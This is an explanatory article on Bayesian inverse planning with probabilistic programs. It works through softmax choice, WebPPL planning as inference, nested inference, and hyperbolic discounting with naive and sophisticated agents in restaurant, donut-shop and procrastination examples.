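# Bayesian inverse planning for biased and time-inconsistent agents, using probabilistic programs

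## Inferring what people value from what they do

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for inferring an agent's values and beliefs from its actions. An observer starts with a model of planning that takes an agent's values and beliefs and returns the actions the agent is likely to take. The observer then works backwards to find which values and beliefs would have made the observed actions likely. Most such work assumes that the agent plans well apart from occasional slips. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) dropped that assumption and modeled agents that can hold false beliefs and make plans they later abandon. They wrote the planner as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over its outputs, and used Bayesian inference to recover the agent's values and biases together.

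Researchers often want to infer what people value from the choices they make. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives two examples. A labor economist watches workers choose between job offers and wants to know what they care about in a job. A health economist sees which treatments physicians order and wants to know how they trade risk against benefit. Both researchers have a log of decisions but no direct record of the values behind them. Asking people often doesn't help much, since few of us could put numbers on what we want from a job or a holiday.

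### From values to actions and back

A utility function, U, gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, before any discounting for delay. For a single choice between two lunches, an observer needs little more than this. But most choices lead to further choices, and the standard way to describe such a sequence is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the utility of taking each action in each state. The agent always knows the current state. In golf, for example, the state includes the hole, the score and where the ball lies. An action is a choice of club and shot, the ball may land in several places, and each stroke reduces utility by one point.

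In an MDP the worth of an action includes whatever it leads to. If s is the current state and a an action, the expected utility of a is

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent expects to take there, and E means an average over the possibilities. A tee shot is worth its own cost of one stroke plus whatever the player can expect from the place where the ball comes to rest.

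An agent that always took the action with the highest expected utility would be too perfect to fit real data, because one slip would have probability zero under the model. So modelers usually assume softmax choice, in which the probability C(a; s) of choosing action a in state s follows

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a))

The noise parameter α measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Suppose one of two actions is better by one unit of utility. With α = 0 the agent picks it half the time, with α = 1 about 73% of the time, and with α = 5 more than 99% of the time.

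Bayes' rule turns this around. Given some actions, the probability of a utility function is

P(U | actions) ∝ P(actions | U) × P(U)

Here P(U) is the prior, the probability the observer gave U before seeing any actions, and P(actions | U) comes from the softmax planner. For example, suppose a colleague eats at one of two cafés. The observer thinks it equally likely that she values the first café one unit more or one unit less than the second, and sets α = 1. One visit to the first café raises the probability that she prefers it from 50% to 73%, and three visits raise it to 95%. If the observer had assumed α = 5, one visit would have raised it to 99%. How much each action counts as evidence therefore depends on the assumed noise, which matters a lot when the agent's errors are not really noise.

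### One idea in three fields

Economists were the first to infer what people value from what they do, a method they call structural estimation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces its development from Daniel McFadden's 1973 models of one-off choices to John Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices. The purpose was to predict behavior under untried policies. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and co-workers used the cars that Danish owners bought and traded under the existing tax to estimate what those owners value, then computed how the same people would behave under other tax rates. A statistical summary of past behavior could not have supported these predictions, but estimated utilities can, because they are assumed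 to stay the same when circumstances change.

In artificial intelligence, the idea is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize a known reward, which plays the role of utility. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behavior. According to Rawat and Rust, they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward function that would let it perform well in some domain. Ng and Russell also found that many reward functions fit the same behavior, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because it makes all actions equally good.

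Kang proves that the economists' model and the most widely used modern version of inverse reinforcement learning give the same softmax choice probabilities, once the scale and average of the noise are set to match. In the economists' model, the agent always does what is best at that moment, and its choices look random only because outsiders can't see a small private shock to each option's appeal. In the machine-learning version, the agent is rewarded for keeping its choices varied. No amount of recorded choices could distinguish these two explanations of the randomness.

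Cognitive scientists wanted instead to explain how ordinary people understand one another's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared the task to vision, which researchers sometimes describe as inverse graphics. Just as the brain infers a scene from an image, an onlooker infers a goal from an action. Their earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), first set out the framework. In the 2009 experiments, subjects watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. The model treated the dot as an agent that planned in an MDP and chose its steps by softmax, with a small penalty for every step until it reached its goal. It then inferred the goal by Bayes' rule.

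The model's inferences matched people's in some fairly subtle cases. When the wall in the maze had a gap and the dot went around the wall anyway, subjects thought it less likely that the dot was heading for the goal that the gap would have made quicker to reach. They did not draw this inference from the same detour when the wall was solid.

Baker and colleagues' simplest model gave the dot a single fixed goal, so it could account for a detour only as noise. Its predictions correlated 0.82 with the ratings of 16 subjects, compared with 0.97 for a model in which the dot's goal could change. In a second experiment, also with 16 subjects, people saw a longer path first and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment. The gap was much wider there, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.95. Some of these results can be explained without an elaborate planning model, since a crude rule based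 only on the dot's latest move scored 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second. Still, subjects plainly looked for a reason for a detour rather than treating it as random.

### Why random noise is a poor model of error

Softmax models random error, like the scatter of a dart player's throws around the target. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) argue in their online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, that much human error is of a different kind. Their main example is Fred, who smokes every day. He has tried to quit several times and still wants to. He knows the health effects and, from experience, what the cravings are like.

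An observer has a log of thirty days, with smoking on every one, and uses the softmax model with α = 1 to compare two hypotheses: Fred values a day of smoking one unit more than a day without, or one unit less. Each day multiplies the odds in favor of the first by about 2.7, so after thirty days the odds are roughly ten trillion to one that Fred prefers to smoke. Assuming more noise helps the second hypothesis only to a point, because a softmax agent choosing between two options never has more than a 50% chance of picking the one it values less. If Fred would rather not smoke, the model must predict at least as many smoke-free days as smoking days, and the log has no smoke-free days.

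The observer therefore concludes that Fred likes smoking and seldom errs. This model is excellent at predicting what Fred will do tomorrow but wrong about what he values, and more data of the same kind will only make the observer more confident in it. Evans and colleagues use a similar example, a smoker who regrets the habit, to argue that a model can predict behavior well without identifying what the person values. The mistake shows when the observer has to explain other behavior, such as why Fred buys nicotine patches and throws his cigarettes away. It also shows when someone uses the inferred utilities to help Fred, because a system that took them at face value would keep supplying him with cigarettes.

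The economists' interpretation of the noise has the same problem. Their standard model draws a new private shock on each occasion, so thirty smoking days would require a long run of shocks in the same direction, which is as improbable as a long run of slips. A shock that persisted from day to day would fit the log better, but it would imply that, overall, Fred wanted to smoke.

An observer can often explain odd behavior by a false belief, since a perfectly rational agent with wrong information can do foolish things, and the method allows for this. But Fred is well informed. One could still insist that he believes, for a few minutes at a time, that smoking is worth it, and that the belief gives way to regret once he has finished the cigarette. The textbook has a good reply to this. In the standard models, an agent changes its beliefs when it observes something, and a craving changes what Fred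 wants without giving him any evidence about the world.

Such errors are distinctive because they are predictable and limited to particular tasks. Someone who hands in every assignment at the last minute, while always planning to finish early, may be punctual and careful in everything else. A single noise parameter can't represent that person, because a value of α low enough to account for the assignments would make the model predict haphazard behavior everywhere else. The textbook's other examples include forgetting random strings of letters and making mistakes in long division. It sorts systematic errors loosely into two groups. Cognitive bounds come from limited time and memory, and affect any agent, human or machine, on a large enough problem. Cognitive biases, which include Fred's trouble, are errors that people make even on problems that would be trivial for a simple computer.

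### Time inconsistency

The main bias in the founding paper is time inconsistency, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them without learning anything new. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow takes the $100, but prefers to wait for the $110 when the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Each choice is reasonable on its own. But on day 30 the second choice has become the same as the first, and the person who had planned to wait takes the $100.

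This pattern follows if people weight an outcome by 1/(1 + d), where d is its delay in days. The $100 now has a weight of 1, while the $110 tomorrow has a weight of one half and is worth only $55 to them. A month out, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about $3.44, so they prefer the larger sum. The weights drop steeply over the first day and hardly at all between the thirtieth and the thirty-first. Psychologists and economists call this weighting hyperbolic discounting. Impatience alone would not produce the reversal. A person who discounted everything by a constant fraction per day, however large, would rank the two sums the same way at any distance, because the extra day always reduces the value by the same fraction.

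This difference matters to an observer because the person who takes the $100 does not value it above $110. Before discounting, $110 has the higher utility, and the person chooses $100 because of the delay. Fred's smoking can be explained the same way. From a distance he prefers health to cigarettes, but when a cigarette is within reach, he gives its pleasure full weight and the harm to his health, which is years away, very little. A planner with this kind of discounting can value quitting above smoking and still smoke every day, which no softmax agent could do. Its behavior over longer periods depends on whether it foresees its own reversals. Economists call agents that do "sophisticated" and agents that don't "naive".

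### The proposal

Owain Evans, then at Oxford, and Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman at Stanford first circulated their paper in 2015, and Evans presented it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in February 2016. The Future of Life Institute, which funds research on risks from advanced technology, had recommended $227,212 for the project. In *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, the institute's page on the grant, Kumar (2016) describes the project's aim as learning human preferences from data even though people plan imperfectly and act on impulse. The page also lists a companion workshop paper on agents who plan greedily or look only a short way ahead, and the online textbook, which Evans began in spring 2016 with help from Daniel Filan and John Salvatier.

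Earlier work represented all human error with α. Evans and his co-authors gave the planner further parameters for its discounting and its beliefs, and inferred everything jointly using Bayes' rule. The observer treats "Fred likes smoking" and "Fred is tempted" as rival explanations of the same actions, rather than assuming in advance that Fred is biased. It raises or lowers the probability of each explanation according to how well it accounts for those actions. In slides for the conference talk, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman also suggested that a system able to separate a person's biases from their preferences could help the person overcome those biases.

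The grant summary also promised to test the algorithms on real-world data and compare the results with people's own judgments about their preferences. The 2016 paper fulfilled these promises only in part. Its agents walk around a small grid of restaurants, and its human subjects judge the preferences of a fictional diner rather than their own. The paper lists more realistic domains as a priority for later work.

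Ten years later, the assumption they criticized is still the usual one. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call the assumption of near-optimal behavior "a big limitation" where people are still learning how to act well. Some recent work does model the biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovers attentional biases from the paths of simulated drivers, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits what a language model appears to value together with its discounting, short-sightedness and noise.

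## An agent written as a probabilistic program

Evans and colleagues wanted a planner whose flaws they could add, remove and adjust. They wrote it in WebPPL, a small language based on JavaScript that Goodman and Stuhlmüller published in 2014. A WebPPL program makes random choices, so it defines a probability for each possible output rather than a single result.

### Random draws and reweighting

In WebPPL, `flip` tosses a coin, `uniformDraw` picks an item from a list with equal probability, and `sample` draws from any given distribution. The central operation is `Infer`, which takes a program that makes random choices and returns the probability of each possible output. For a program that tosses two fair coins and counts the heads, `Infer` returns 25% for none, 50% for one and 25% for two. According to WebPPL's *Inference* documentation, computing these probabilities exactly is intractable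 in general, so `Infer` often approximates them. The examples below are small enough to work out by hand.

`condition` keeps only the runs in which a given statement is true. Suppose a program tosses three coins, conditions on exactly two heads, and returns the first coin. Of the eight equally likely runs, three have two heads, and the first coin is heads in two of those, so `Infer` gives heads a probability of two thirds. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, describe a "guess-and-check" method that runs the program, discards the run if the condition fails, and tries again. It can be very slow, but it always gives the right distribution.

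`factor` is a softer version. `factor(x)` adds x to the log-probability of a run, which multiplies the run's weight by exp(x). If the three-coin program uses the number of heads as x, a run with no heads has weight 1 and a run with three heads has weight exp(3), or about 20. The first coin is now heads 73% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a softmax agent with α = 1 picks an option that is better by one unit 73% of the time.

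WebPPL defines `condition` in terms of `factor`, since discarding a run is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Both operations produce an error outside an inference, according to WebPPL's *Conditioning* page. A weight of 20 is meaningful only relative to the weights of the other runs, which `Infer` compares. The last operation needed here is `expectation`, which returns the average of a distribution over numbers.

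### Planning as inference

The textbook's chapter *Agents as probabilistic programs* builds an agent from these general-purpose operations. The agent, Tom, has to choose between an Italian and a French restaurant. At first, Tom cares only about eating pizza, which the Italian restaurant serves and the French one doesn't. The program picks a restaurant at random, conditions on Tom eating pizza, and returns the restaurant. `Infer` gives the Italian restaurant a probability of 1.

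This technique is called planning as inference. The program conditions on the desired outcome and infers which action led to it. Comparing the two restaurants directly would be easier for a choice this simple, but an observer will later need to reason about Tom, and it helps if Tom's planning and the observer's reasoning use the same inference methods.

In the next version Tom cares about the quality of the meal, and both restaurants have good and bad nights.

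| | Bad meal (−10) | Good meal (6) | Spectacular meal (8) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| French | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5.3 |

Conditioning on the best outcome no longer works. The Italian restaurant is four times as likely as the French one to serve a spectacular meal, so a program that conditioned on a spectacular meal would send Tom there 80% of the time. But the Italian restaurant is also four times as likely to serve a bad meal, which Tom hates, and the program would ignore that.

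So the program uses `factor` instead. It picks a restaurant at random, computes that restaurant's expected utility, and calls `factor` with α times the result. With α = 1, the Italian restaurant gets a weight of exp(3.2), about 24.5, and the French one gets exp(5.3), about 200.3. Tom therefore chooses French with probability 200.3/224.8, or about 89%, as under the softmax rule. With α = 2, he would choose French more than 98% of the time.

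The program has to average over the possible meals before it applies the weight. Suppose it instead draws a restaurant and a meal in the same run and calls `factor` with the utility of that meal. A run with a spectacular meal gets a weight of exp(8), about 2,981, a run with a good meal gets about 403, and a run with a bad meal gets a negligible weight. The average weight is then about 838 for the Italian restaurant and 512 for the French one, so Tom goes Italian 62% of the time. In effect, this program lets Tom choose how good his meal will be as well as where he eats. The mistake is easy to miss because the program looks so much like the correct one.

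Drawing actions uniformly is also an assumption. If the programmer listed the Italian restaurant's front and side doors as separate actions, each door would get a weight of 24.5, and Tom's chance of eating Italian would rise from 11% to about 20%, even though his tastes hadn't changed. Anyone who infers utilities from a softmax model therefore has to be careful about what counts as one action.

### Sequences of choices

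An agent making a single choice only has to average over outcomes. In a sequence of choices, an action's expected utility also includes the expected utility of the next action, so the program needs two functions that call each other. In the sketch below, `choose` returns the probability of each action and `worth` computes an action's expected utility. The state includes the number of actions the agent has left.

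```
choose(state):
    Infer the distribution of:
        action = uniformDraw(actions open in state)
        factor(alpha * worth(state, action))
        return action

worth(state, action):
    now = U(state, action)
    if this is the last action: return now
    later = expectation of:
        nextState  = result of taking action in state
        nextAction = sample(choose(nextState))   // self-forecast
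        return worth(nextState, nextAction)
    return now + later
```

To choose an action, the agent must evaluate each option. This requires predicting its next choice, which depends in turn on the choice after that. The recursion ends at the last action, where only the immediate utility counts, and the program then uses the later values to compute the earlier ones. Unless the program stores intermediate results, it repeats much of this computation.

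A small example from the chapter *Sequential decision problems: MDPs* shows what the self-forecast does. An agent starts at 0 on a line of whole numbers and takes four actions. Each time, it can step left, step right or stay where it is. An action taken at 3 has a utility of 1, and all others have a utility of 0. The agent can therefore get a total utility of at most 1, by stepping right three times and taking its last action at 3. The textbook sets α to 100, and the agent steps right every time.

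With α = 1 the agent often chooses a worse action, and it allows for this when it plans. Suppose it has reached 2 with two actions left. A step right will earn 1 and the other moves will earn nothing, so it steps right with probability e/(e + 2), or 58%. Reaching 2 is worth only 0.58 as a result. One step earlier, at 1, the agent steps right 47% of the time. At the start, a step right is worth only 0.27 because the agent expects to make mistakes later, so it steps right 40% of the time, not much more often than if it moved at random.

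Suppose the programmer changes only the line marked as the self-forecast, so that the agent predicts its later choices with α = 100 but still chooses with α = 1. The agent is as prone to slips as before, but wrongly expects not to slip again. It therefore values a step right at the full 1 from the start, and steps right 58% of the time at each point. It reaches 3 in time on about 19% of attempts, compared with 11% for the agent that predicts its own slips correctly. So a false forecast can help an agent, although the biases in the founding paper mostly do harm.

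The programmer can make this change because the agent's simulation of the future is separate from the code that moves the agent through the world. In the textbook, a third function draws an action from the agent, updates the state and repeats. For an ideal agent in an MDP, this function and the agent's own simulation predict the same future. For a biased agent, the two can differ because the agent mispredicts its own later choices or has false beliefs about the world. Evans and colleagues call the simulation in their own program a "potentially biased" model of the agent's decision-making.

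The textbook's main example uses the same two functions on a street map. Bob has just left work and wants to eat. A vegetarian salad bar has a utility of 3, a noodle shop 2, and each of two donut shops 1, and every step he walks subtracts 0.1. The salad bar is seven steps from where he starts, so its net utility is 2.3. The net utility is 1.5 for the noodle shop, 0.6 for the southern donut shop and 0.5 for the northern one. With little noise, Bob goes to the salad bar.

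Bob's shortest route takes him past the northern donut shop. At its door, a donut is worth 0.9 to him and the salad bar 2.7, so he keeps walking. The gap is 1.8, the same as when he set out, because each step has brought him closer to both, so he has no reason to change his mind. To get an agent that plans to eat salad but ends up with a donut, the programmer has to change how `worth` treats delay.

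### An inference inside an inference

So far, `Infer` has worked out what an agent will do, given its utilities. An observer has the opposite problem, and solves it with a second program built around the first:

```
explain(record):
    Infer the distribution of:
        U = sample(prior over utility functions)
        for each (state, action) in record:
            p = probability that choose(state), run with U, gives action
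            factor(log(p))
        return U
```

The observer draws a candidate utility function, simulates the agent with it, and weights the run by the probability that the simulated agent does what the real agent did. This is nested inference because the observer's `Infer` calls `choose`, which contains its own `Infer`.

For example, suppose an observer knows how Tom feels about bad and good meals but not whether a spectacular one is worth 8 to him, as before, or 30. If it is worth 30, the Italian restaurant's expected utility rises to 7.6 and the French one's to 6.4, and Tom chooses the Italian restaurant 77% of the time instead of 11%. The observer initially considers both values equally likely. After seeing Tom go to the Italian restaurant once, the observer gives the higher value a probability of 0.77/(0.77 + 0.11), or about 88%. If Tom had gone to the French restaurant, that probability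 would have fallen to 21%.

These answers depend on keeping the two inferences separate. Suppose a programmer merged them into a single `Infer` that drew a utility function and a restaurant, called `factor` with the restaurant's expected utility, and conditioned on the restaurant Tom actually chose. After a visit to the French restaurant, this program would give the higher value a probability of 75% instead of 21%, because the restaurant's expected utility is 6.4 under that hypothesis and 5.3 under the other. Wherever Tom ate, the program would favor the hypothesis that gave his chosen restaurant the higher expected utility. The inner `Infer` prevents this by scaling the weights on Tom's options to add up to 1 under each hypothesis, so the evidence from his choice depends on how the restaurant compares with the alternative. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (2025)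 calls the ability to nest this scaling step "a striking feature of probabilistic programming".

Agents can also reason about one another in this way. In the textbook's chapter *Multi-agent models*, two friends who have lost their phones each try to guess which of two bars the other will go to. By default, each would pick the popular bar 55% of the time. If one of them takes the other's habit into account and conditions on their meeting, that friend picks the popular bar 60% of the time. If they reason about each other's reasoning to a depth of ten, the probability rises to 98%.

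The recursion between `choose` and `worth` has much the same structure, with the agent's later self in the role of the friend. The textbook compares planning a sequence of choices to a game in which the other player is oneself at a later time. Many familiar forms of weakness of will fit this description. For example, someone who buys a year's gym membership in January is predicting that their later self will use it, and that prediction may well be wrong.

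### What a program adds to an equation

Equations could express everything in these sketches, and the 2016 paper defines its agents as equations before translating them into WebPPL. The program's advantage is mostly practical. With equations, each new bias may require a new method for computing the answer, whereas a WebPPL programmer can change a line of `worth` and leave `explain` as it is. `Infer` then computes the observer's resulting inferences.

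Programs are also more flexible than some older formalisms. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) compare them with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing which variables influence which. A network can show beliefs and desires leading to an action, but unlike a program, it has a fixed set of variables and can't represent one inference inside another. Goodman and colleagues argue that a simple probabilistic programming language can express any probabilistic model that a computer could run.

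A probabilistic programming language can express any model, but it doesn't show which model is right. A programmer has to think of each bias, work out how it affects planning and write the code. If the programmer had never thought of temptation, `Infer` would produce the same wrong interpretation of Fred's smoking as the softmax observer did. Hyperbolic discounting is easy to add because psychologists had already given it a formula. Many other errors have no formula. Modeling people who forget passwords, for instance, would require a model of memory, which the discounting parameters don't provide.

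It is also easy to write a program that lets an agent choose things outside its control. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, Zoe wants to run into Ali after work but doesn't know which bar he will choose. A natural-looking WebPPL program draws a bar for each of them and then uses `factor` to favor the runs in which they meet. It predicts that they will almost certainly meet, as though Zoe could decide where Ali goes. This is the same error as letting Tom choose his luck. WebPPL tracks random variables but not who controls them, and Chandra and colleagues report that even experienced programmers often make this mistake.

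A programmer modeling a biased agent expects strange choices and so may mistake a bug for a bias. Working through a small case by hand, as with the two restaurants, is one way to catch the bug.

Another way is to use a language that rules out such agents. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced memo, a language in which the programmer states which agent makes each choice and which agent holds each belief. If an agent's choice depends on something that agent doesn't know, memo reports an error instead of running the program. Agents can still hold false beliefs, because memo stores what one agent thinks about another separately from what the other does. On PyPI's *memo lang* page, its developers report that some models have shrunk to a third of their former length or less. Memo's checks catch impossible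 agents, but the programmer still has to specify any biases.

WebPPL is no longer actively maintained. According to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org* page, the textbook runs on a 2019 version that its maintainers have deliberately frozen, so readers can still edit and run the examples in a browser.

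## Hyperbolic discounting in the program

For Bob to give in at the northern donut shop, the donut's value must rise more than the salad's as he approaches. Hyperbolic discounting has this effect. Adding it to the program takes one extra argument, the delay d, which Evans and colleagues describe in their slides as how far in the future an action would take place.

### The delay argument

An outcome at delay d now counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its utility. With k = 0 the agent doesn't discount at all. With k = 1 an outcome one step away counts for half, and with k = 2 for a third. Evans and colleagues add the delay to both of the earlier equations:

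C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

In the sketch from the previous section, `choose` and `worth` each take d as an argument:

```
choose(state, d):
    Infer the distribution of:
        action = uniformDraw(actions open in state)
        factor(alpha * worth(state, action, d))
        return action

worth(state, action, d):
    now = U(state, action) / (1 + k*d)
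    if this is the last action: return now
    later = expectation of:
        nextState  = result of taking action in state
        nextAction = sample(choose(nextState, d + 1))  // naive
        // sophisticated: sample(choose(nextState, 0))
        return worth(nextState, nextAction, d + 1)
    return now + later
```

Whenever the agent actually acts, the program calls `choose(state, 0)`, because an action taken now has no delay. This reset makes the agent inconsistent. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* points out that a discount rate that varies over time does not create inconsistency by itself. If an agent used the same curve but counted every delay from the moment it left home, the weight it gave each future meal would not change as it moved, so it would never change its mind on the way.

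The delay used in the self-forecast determines which kind of agent the program describes. A naive agent simulates its next choice at delay d + 1, as if its later self would still value outcomes from today's point of view. A sophisticated agent simulates the same choice at delay 0, because its later self will be choosing in its own present. In the line after the forecast, both agents use d + 1 to calculate how much the predicted outcome matters to them now.

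The two agents therefore have the same utilities and the same discounting, and differ only in how they expect to act later. *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) likewise says that, for any discount function, the two types have identical preferences but solve different problems. The WebPPL program uses one function both to work out the naive agent's plan and to simulate what it does, with d distinguishing imagined choices from real ones. PyLCM, an economic modeling package, needs a separate function for each, according to its documentation page *Beta-Delta (Quasi-Hyperbolic) Discounting*.

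### A donut shop on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues give each restaurant two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later, so a donut can be pleasant to eat and unpleasant afterwards. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the 2016 paper. A donut shop has a utility of 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, and a vegetarian café has −10 and then 20. Without discounting, the donut shop's total utility is 0 and the café's is 10. Walking does not affect utility, k = 1, and there is very little noise.

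The donut shop is three steps from the start and the café five, along the same road. At the start, the donut is worth 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.50, and the café is worth −10/6 + 20/7 = 1.19. The values change as the agent walks:

| Steps walked | Steps to donut shop | Value of donut | Steps to café | Value of café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 5 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 3 | 1.50 |

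A naive agent sets out for the café expecting to walk past the donut shop, because it simulates that choice at delay d = 2, where the café still has the higher value (1.19 versus 0.50). When it reaches the shop, d is 0 again and the donut has the higher value (1.67 versus 1.50). With α = 100, the agent chooses the donut almost every time. With α = 1, it would do so only 54% of the time, and noise would hide most of the reversal.

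A sophisticated agent simulates the choice beside the donut shop at delay 0 and correctly predicts that it would go in. The short road therefore leads to a donut, worth 0.50 from the start, and the agent cannot get the 1.19. Suppose there is also a seven-step route to the café that passes no donut shop. Its value is −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97, so the agent takes the detour. The detour has to start early, because if it began right beside the donut shop, the agent would eat the donut instead.

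Alice and Beth take these routes in the 2016 paper. Alice, who is naive, follows the shortest path to the Vegetarian Cafe until she turns off into a donut shop. Beth, who has similar preferences but is sophisticated, walks the long way round. The map also has a second donut shop, slightly nearer the start, which makes Alice's behavior much more informative. Someone who just wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop, and someone who wanted the cafe and felt no temptation would have kept walking, so Alice's route is a poor one for either preference. With only one donut shop, as in the example above, her path would look the same as that of someone who had wanted a donut all along.

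Beth's detour is a form of commitment. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a review of research on decisions over time, defines a taste for commitment as strictly preferring to restrict one's own future choices. Its example is a smoker trying to quit who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet. Beth should be willing to give something up for such a restriction. If someone offered to escort her past the donut shop, the short road would be worth 1.19 to her instead of 0.50.

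But Ericson and Laibson also list as an open question why pure commitment is so rare in markets, and why people will usually pay so little for it, even in experiments designed to measure the demand. This would be surprising if most people were like Beth. Yet few people are completely naive. Collins observes in *Sophisticated present bias* that many of us know we will eat the cookies if there is a jar in the house.

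A programmer could model people who partly foresee their own bias by giving the self-forecast its own, smaller k. In the donut example, suppose an agent's real k is 1 but it expects its later self to have a k of 0.5. It predicts that it will still prefer the café when it is beside the donut shop, by 2.67 to 1.67, so it takes the tempting route past the shop, as Alice does. It would choose the detour only if the expected k reached about 0.9. At least with these numbers, knowing that one is somewhat weak-willed may not help much.

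### Putting off work

The same forecasting error can make an agent procrastinate. In an example based on the textbook's Procrastination Problem, an agent with k = 2 can do a task on any of nine days. Doing the work gives a utility of −1 that day and a reward of 4 the next day. Each day of delay reduces the reward by 0.1.

On the first day, working at once is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33. Working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, because the delay shrinks the cost by two thirds and the reward by much less. Working in two days is worth 0.34. A naive agent therefore decides to work tomorrow. The next day, the cost is immediate again and the reward is slightly smaller, and the agent again decides to wait a day. It waits eight times and works on the ninth day, when it can no longer postpone the work. By then the reward has fallen to 3.2, and working is worth only 0.07.

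An agent with k = 0 works on the first day, because 3 is more than 2.9. Both agents assign the same utilities to the work and the reward. Ainslie (2008), in *Procrastination*, quotes a dictionary that defines procrastinating as putting something off until tomorrow, or from day to day, and the naive agent only ever intends to put the work off until tomorrow.

A longer deadline makes the procrastination worse. Once the reward has dropped below 3, the agent no longer finds the work worthwhile, even on the last day. Given thirty days instead of nine, it would spend more than two weeks planning to work "tomorrow" and then never do the task.

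A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the deadline. It knows that it would work on day nine if it got that far, so on days six, seven and eight it would rather wait. On day five, waiting four days is worth 0.18 and working at once is worth 0.20, so it would work. By the same reasoning, it would wait on days three and four, and work on day two rather than leave the task until day five. On day one it would rather work tomorrow than today, and it can predict that it will, so it delays by only one day and finishes on day two.

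The naive agent's behavior is also very sensitive to k. With k = 1.5 it works on the first day, like an agent that doesn't discount. With k = 1.7 it waits until the ninth. Above k = 2.2 it never works, because even on the last day the discounted reward is less than the cost. An observer who knows the utilities and knows that the agent is naive can therefore infer only that k is below about 1.58 if the agent works on day one, but can place k between about 1.58 and 2.2 if it works on day nine.

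### Other discount curves

Economists more often use a different curve, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting or present bias. It gives an outcome in the present full weight and a later outcome, at delay d, a weight of β × δ^d, where β and δ are usually below 1. Ericson and Laibson call it the most commonly used model of choice over time in behavioral economics. In the program, these weights replace 1/(1 + kd) in the first line of `worth`, and the self-forecast works as before.

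The 2016 paper's definition of naivety differs slightly from O'Donoghue and Rabin's, however. In their 1999 classification, as described in *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a naive person falsely believes that they will discount exponentially in future, by a constant fraction per period. A naive agent in the 2016 paper expects its later selves to keep today's valuation. These beliefs are the same under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, because today's weights fall by a constant fraction from one future period to the next, but they differ under hyperbolic discounting, where that fraction changes with delay.

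The choice of curve can also change what the agent does. With β = 0.4 and δ = 1, the agent still puts off the task until the ninth day, because the effort of working is immediate and everything else gets the same reduced weight. But it walks past the donut shop. When it has to choose, the donut is still one step away, so the pleasure gets the same weight as the regret that follows, making the donut worth 0 and the café 4. If the agent could eat the donut on the spot, the donut would be worth 10 − 4 = 6, and the agent would choose it. A modeler who uses this curve must decide how long the present lasts, and Ericson and Laibson list "How soon is 'now'?" among the field's open questions. The hyperbola largely avoids the problem because its weights fall gradually, which suits a map where temptation grows as the agent walks.

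The evidence for the hyperbola is less direct than its popularity suggests. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found almost the same pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. The pattern was stronger in people who were unsure of their answers and in problems that the experimenters had made more complex. Some of what looks like steep discounting may therefore be difficulty with the arithmetic. But these experiments dealt with money, while the program discounts utility. Ericson and Laibson point out that a person with savings in the bank has little reason to care whether a paycheck arrives on Friday or Monday, but may care a lot about having a donut now. The findings make it risky to use k from experiments on money to predict who will give in to a donut, but they don't show that people resist such temptations.

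### When temptation is unavoidable

Beth's foresight helps her only if she has somewhere else to go. Suppose the road past the donut shop is the only way to the café. Beth can stay where she is, which is worth 0, or set out knowing she will eat the donut, which is worth 0.50. She sets out and eats the donut. Evans and colleagues note that a sophisticated agent chooses inconsistently when it can't avoid a tempting state. At the start Beth prefers the café, but beside the donut shop she prefers the donut. She takes the same path as Alice and differs only in having expected to eat the donut.

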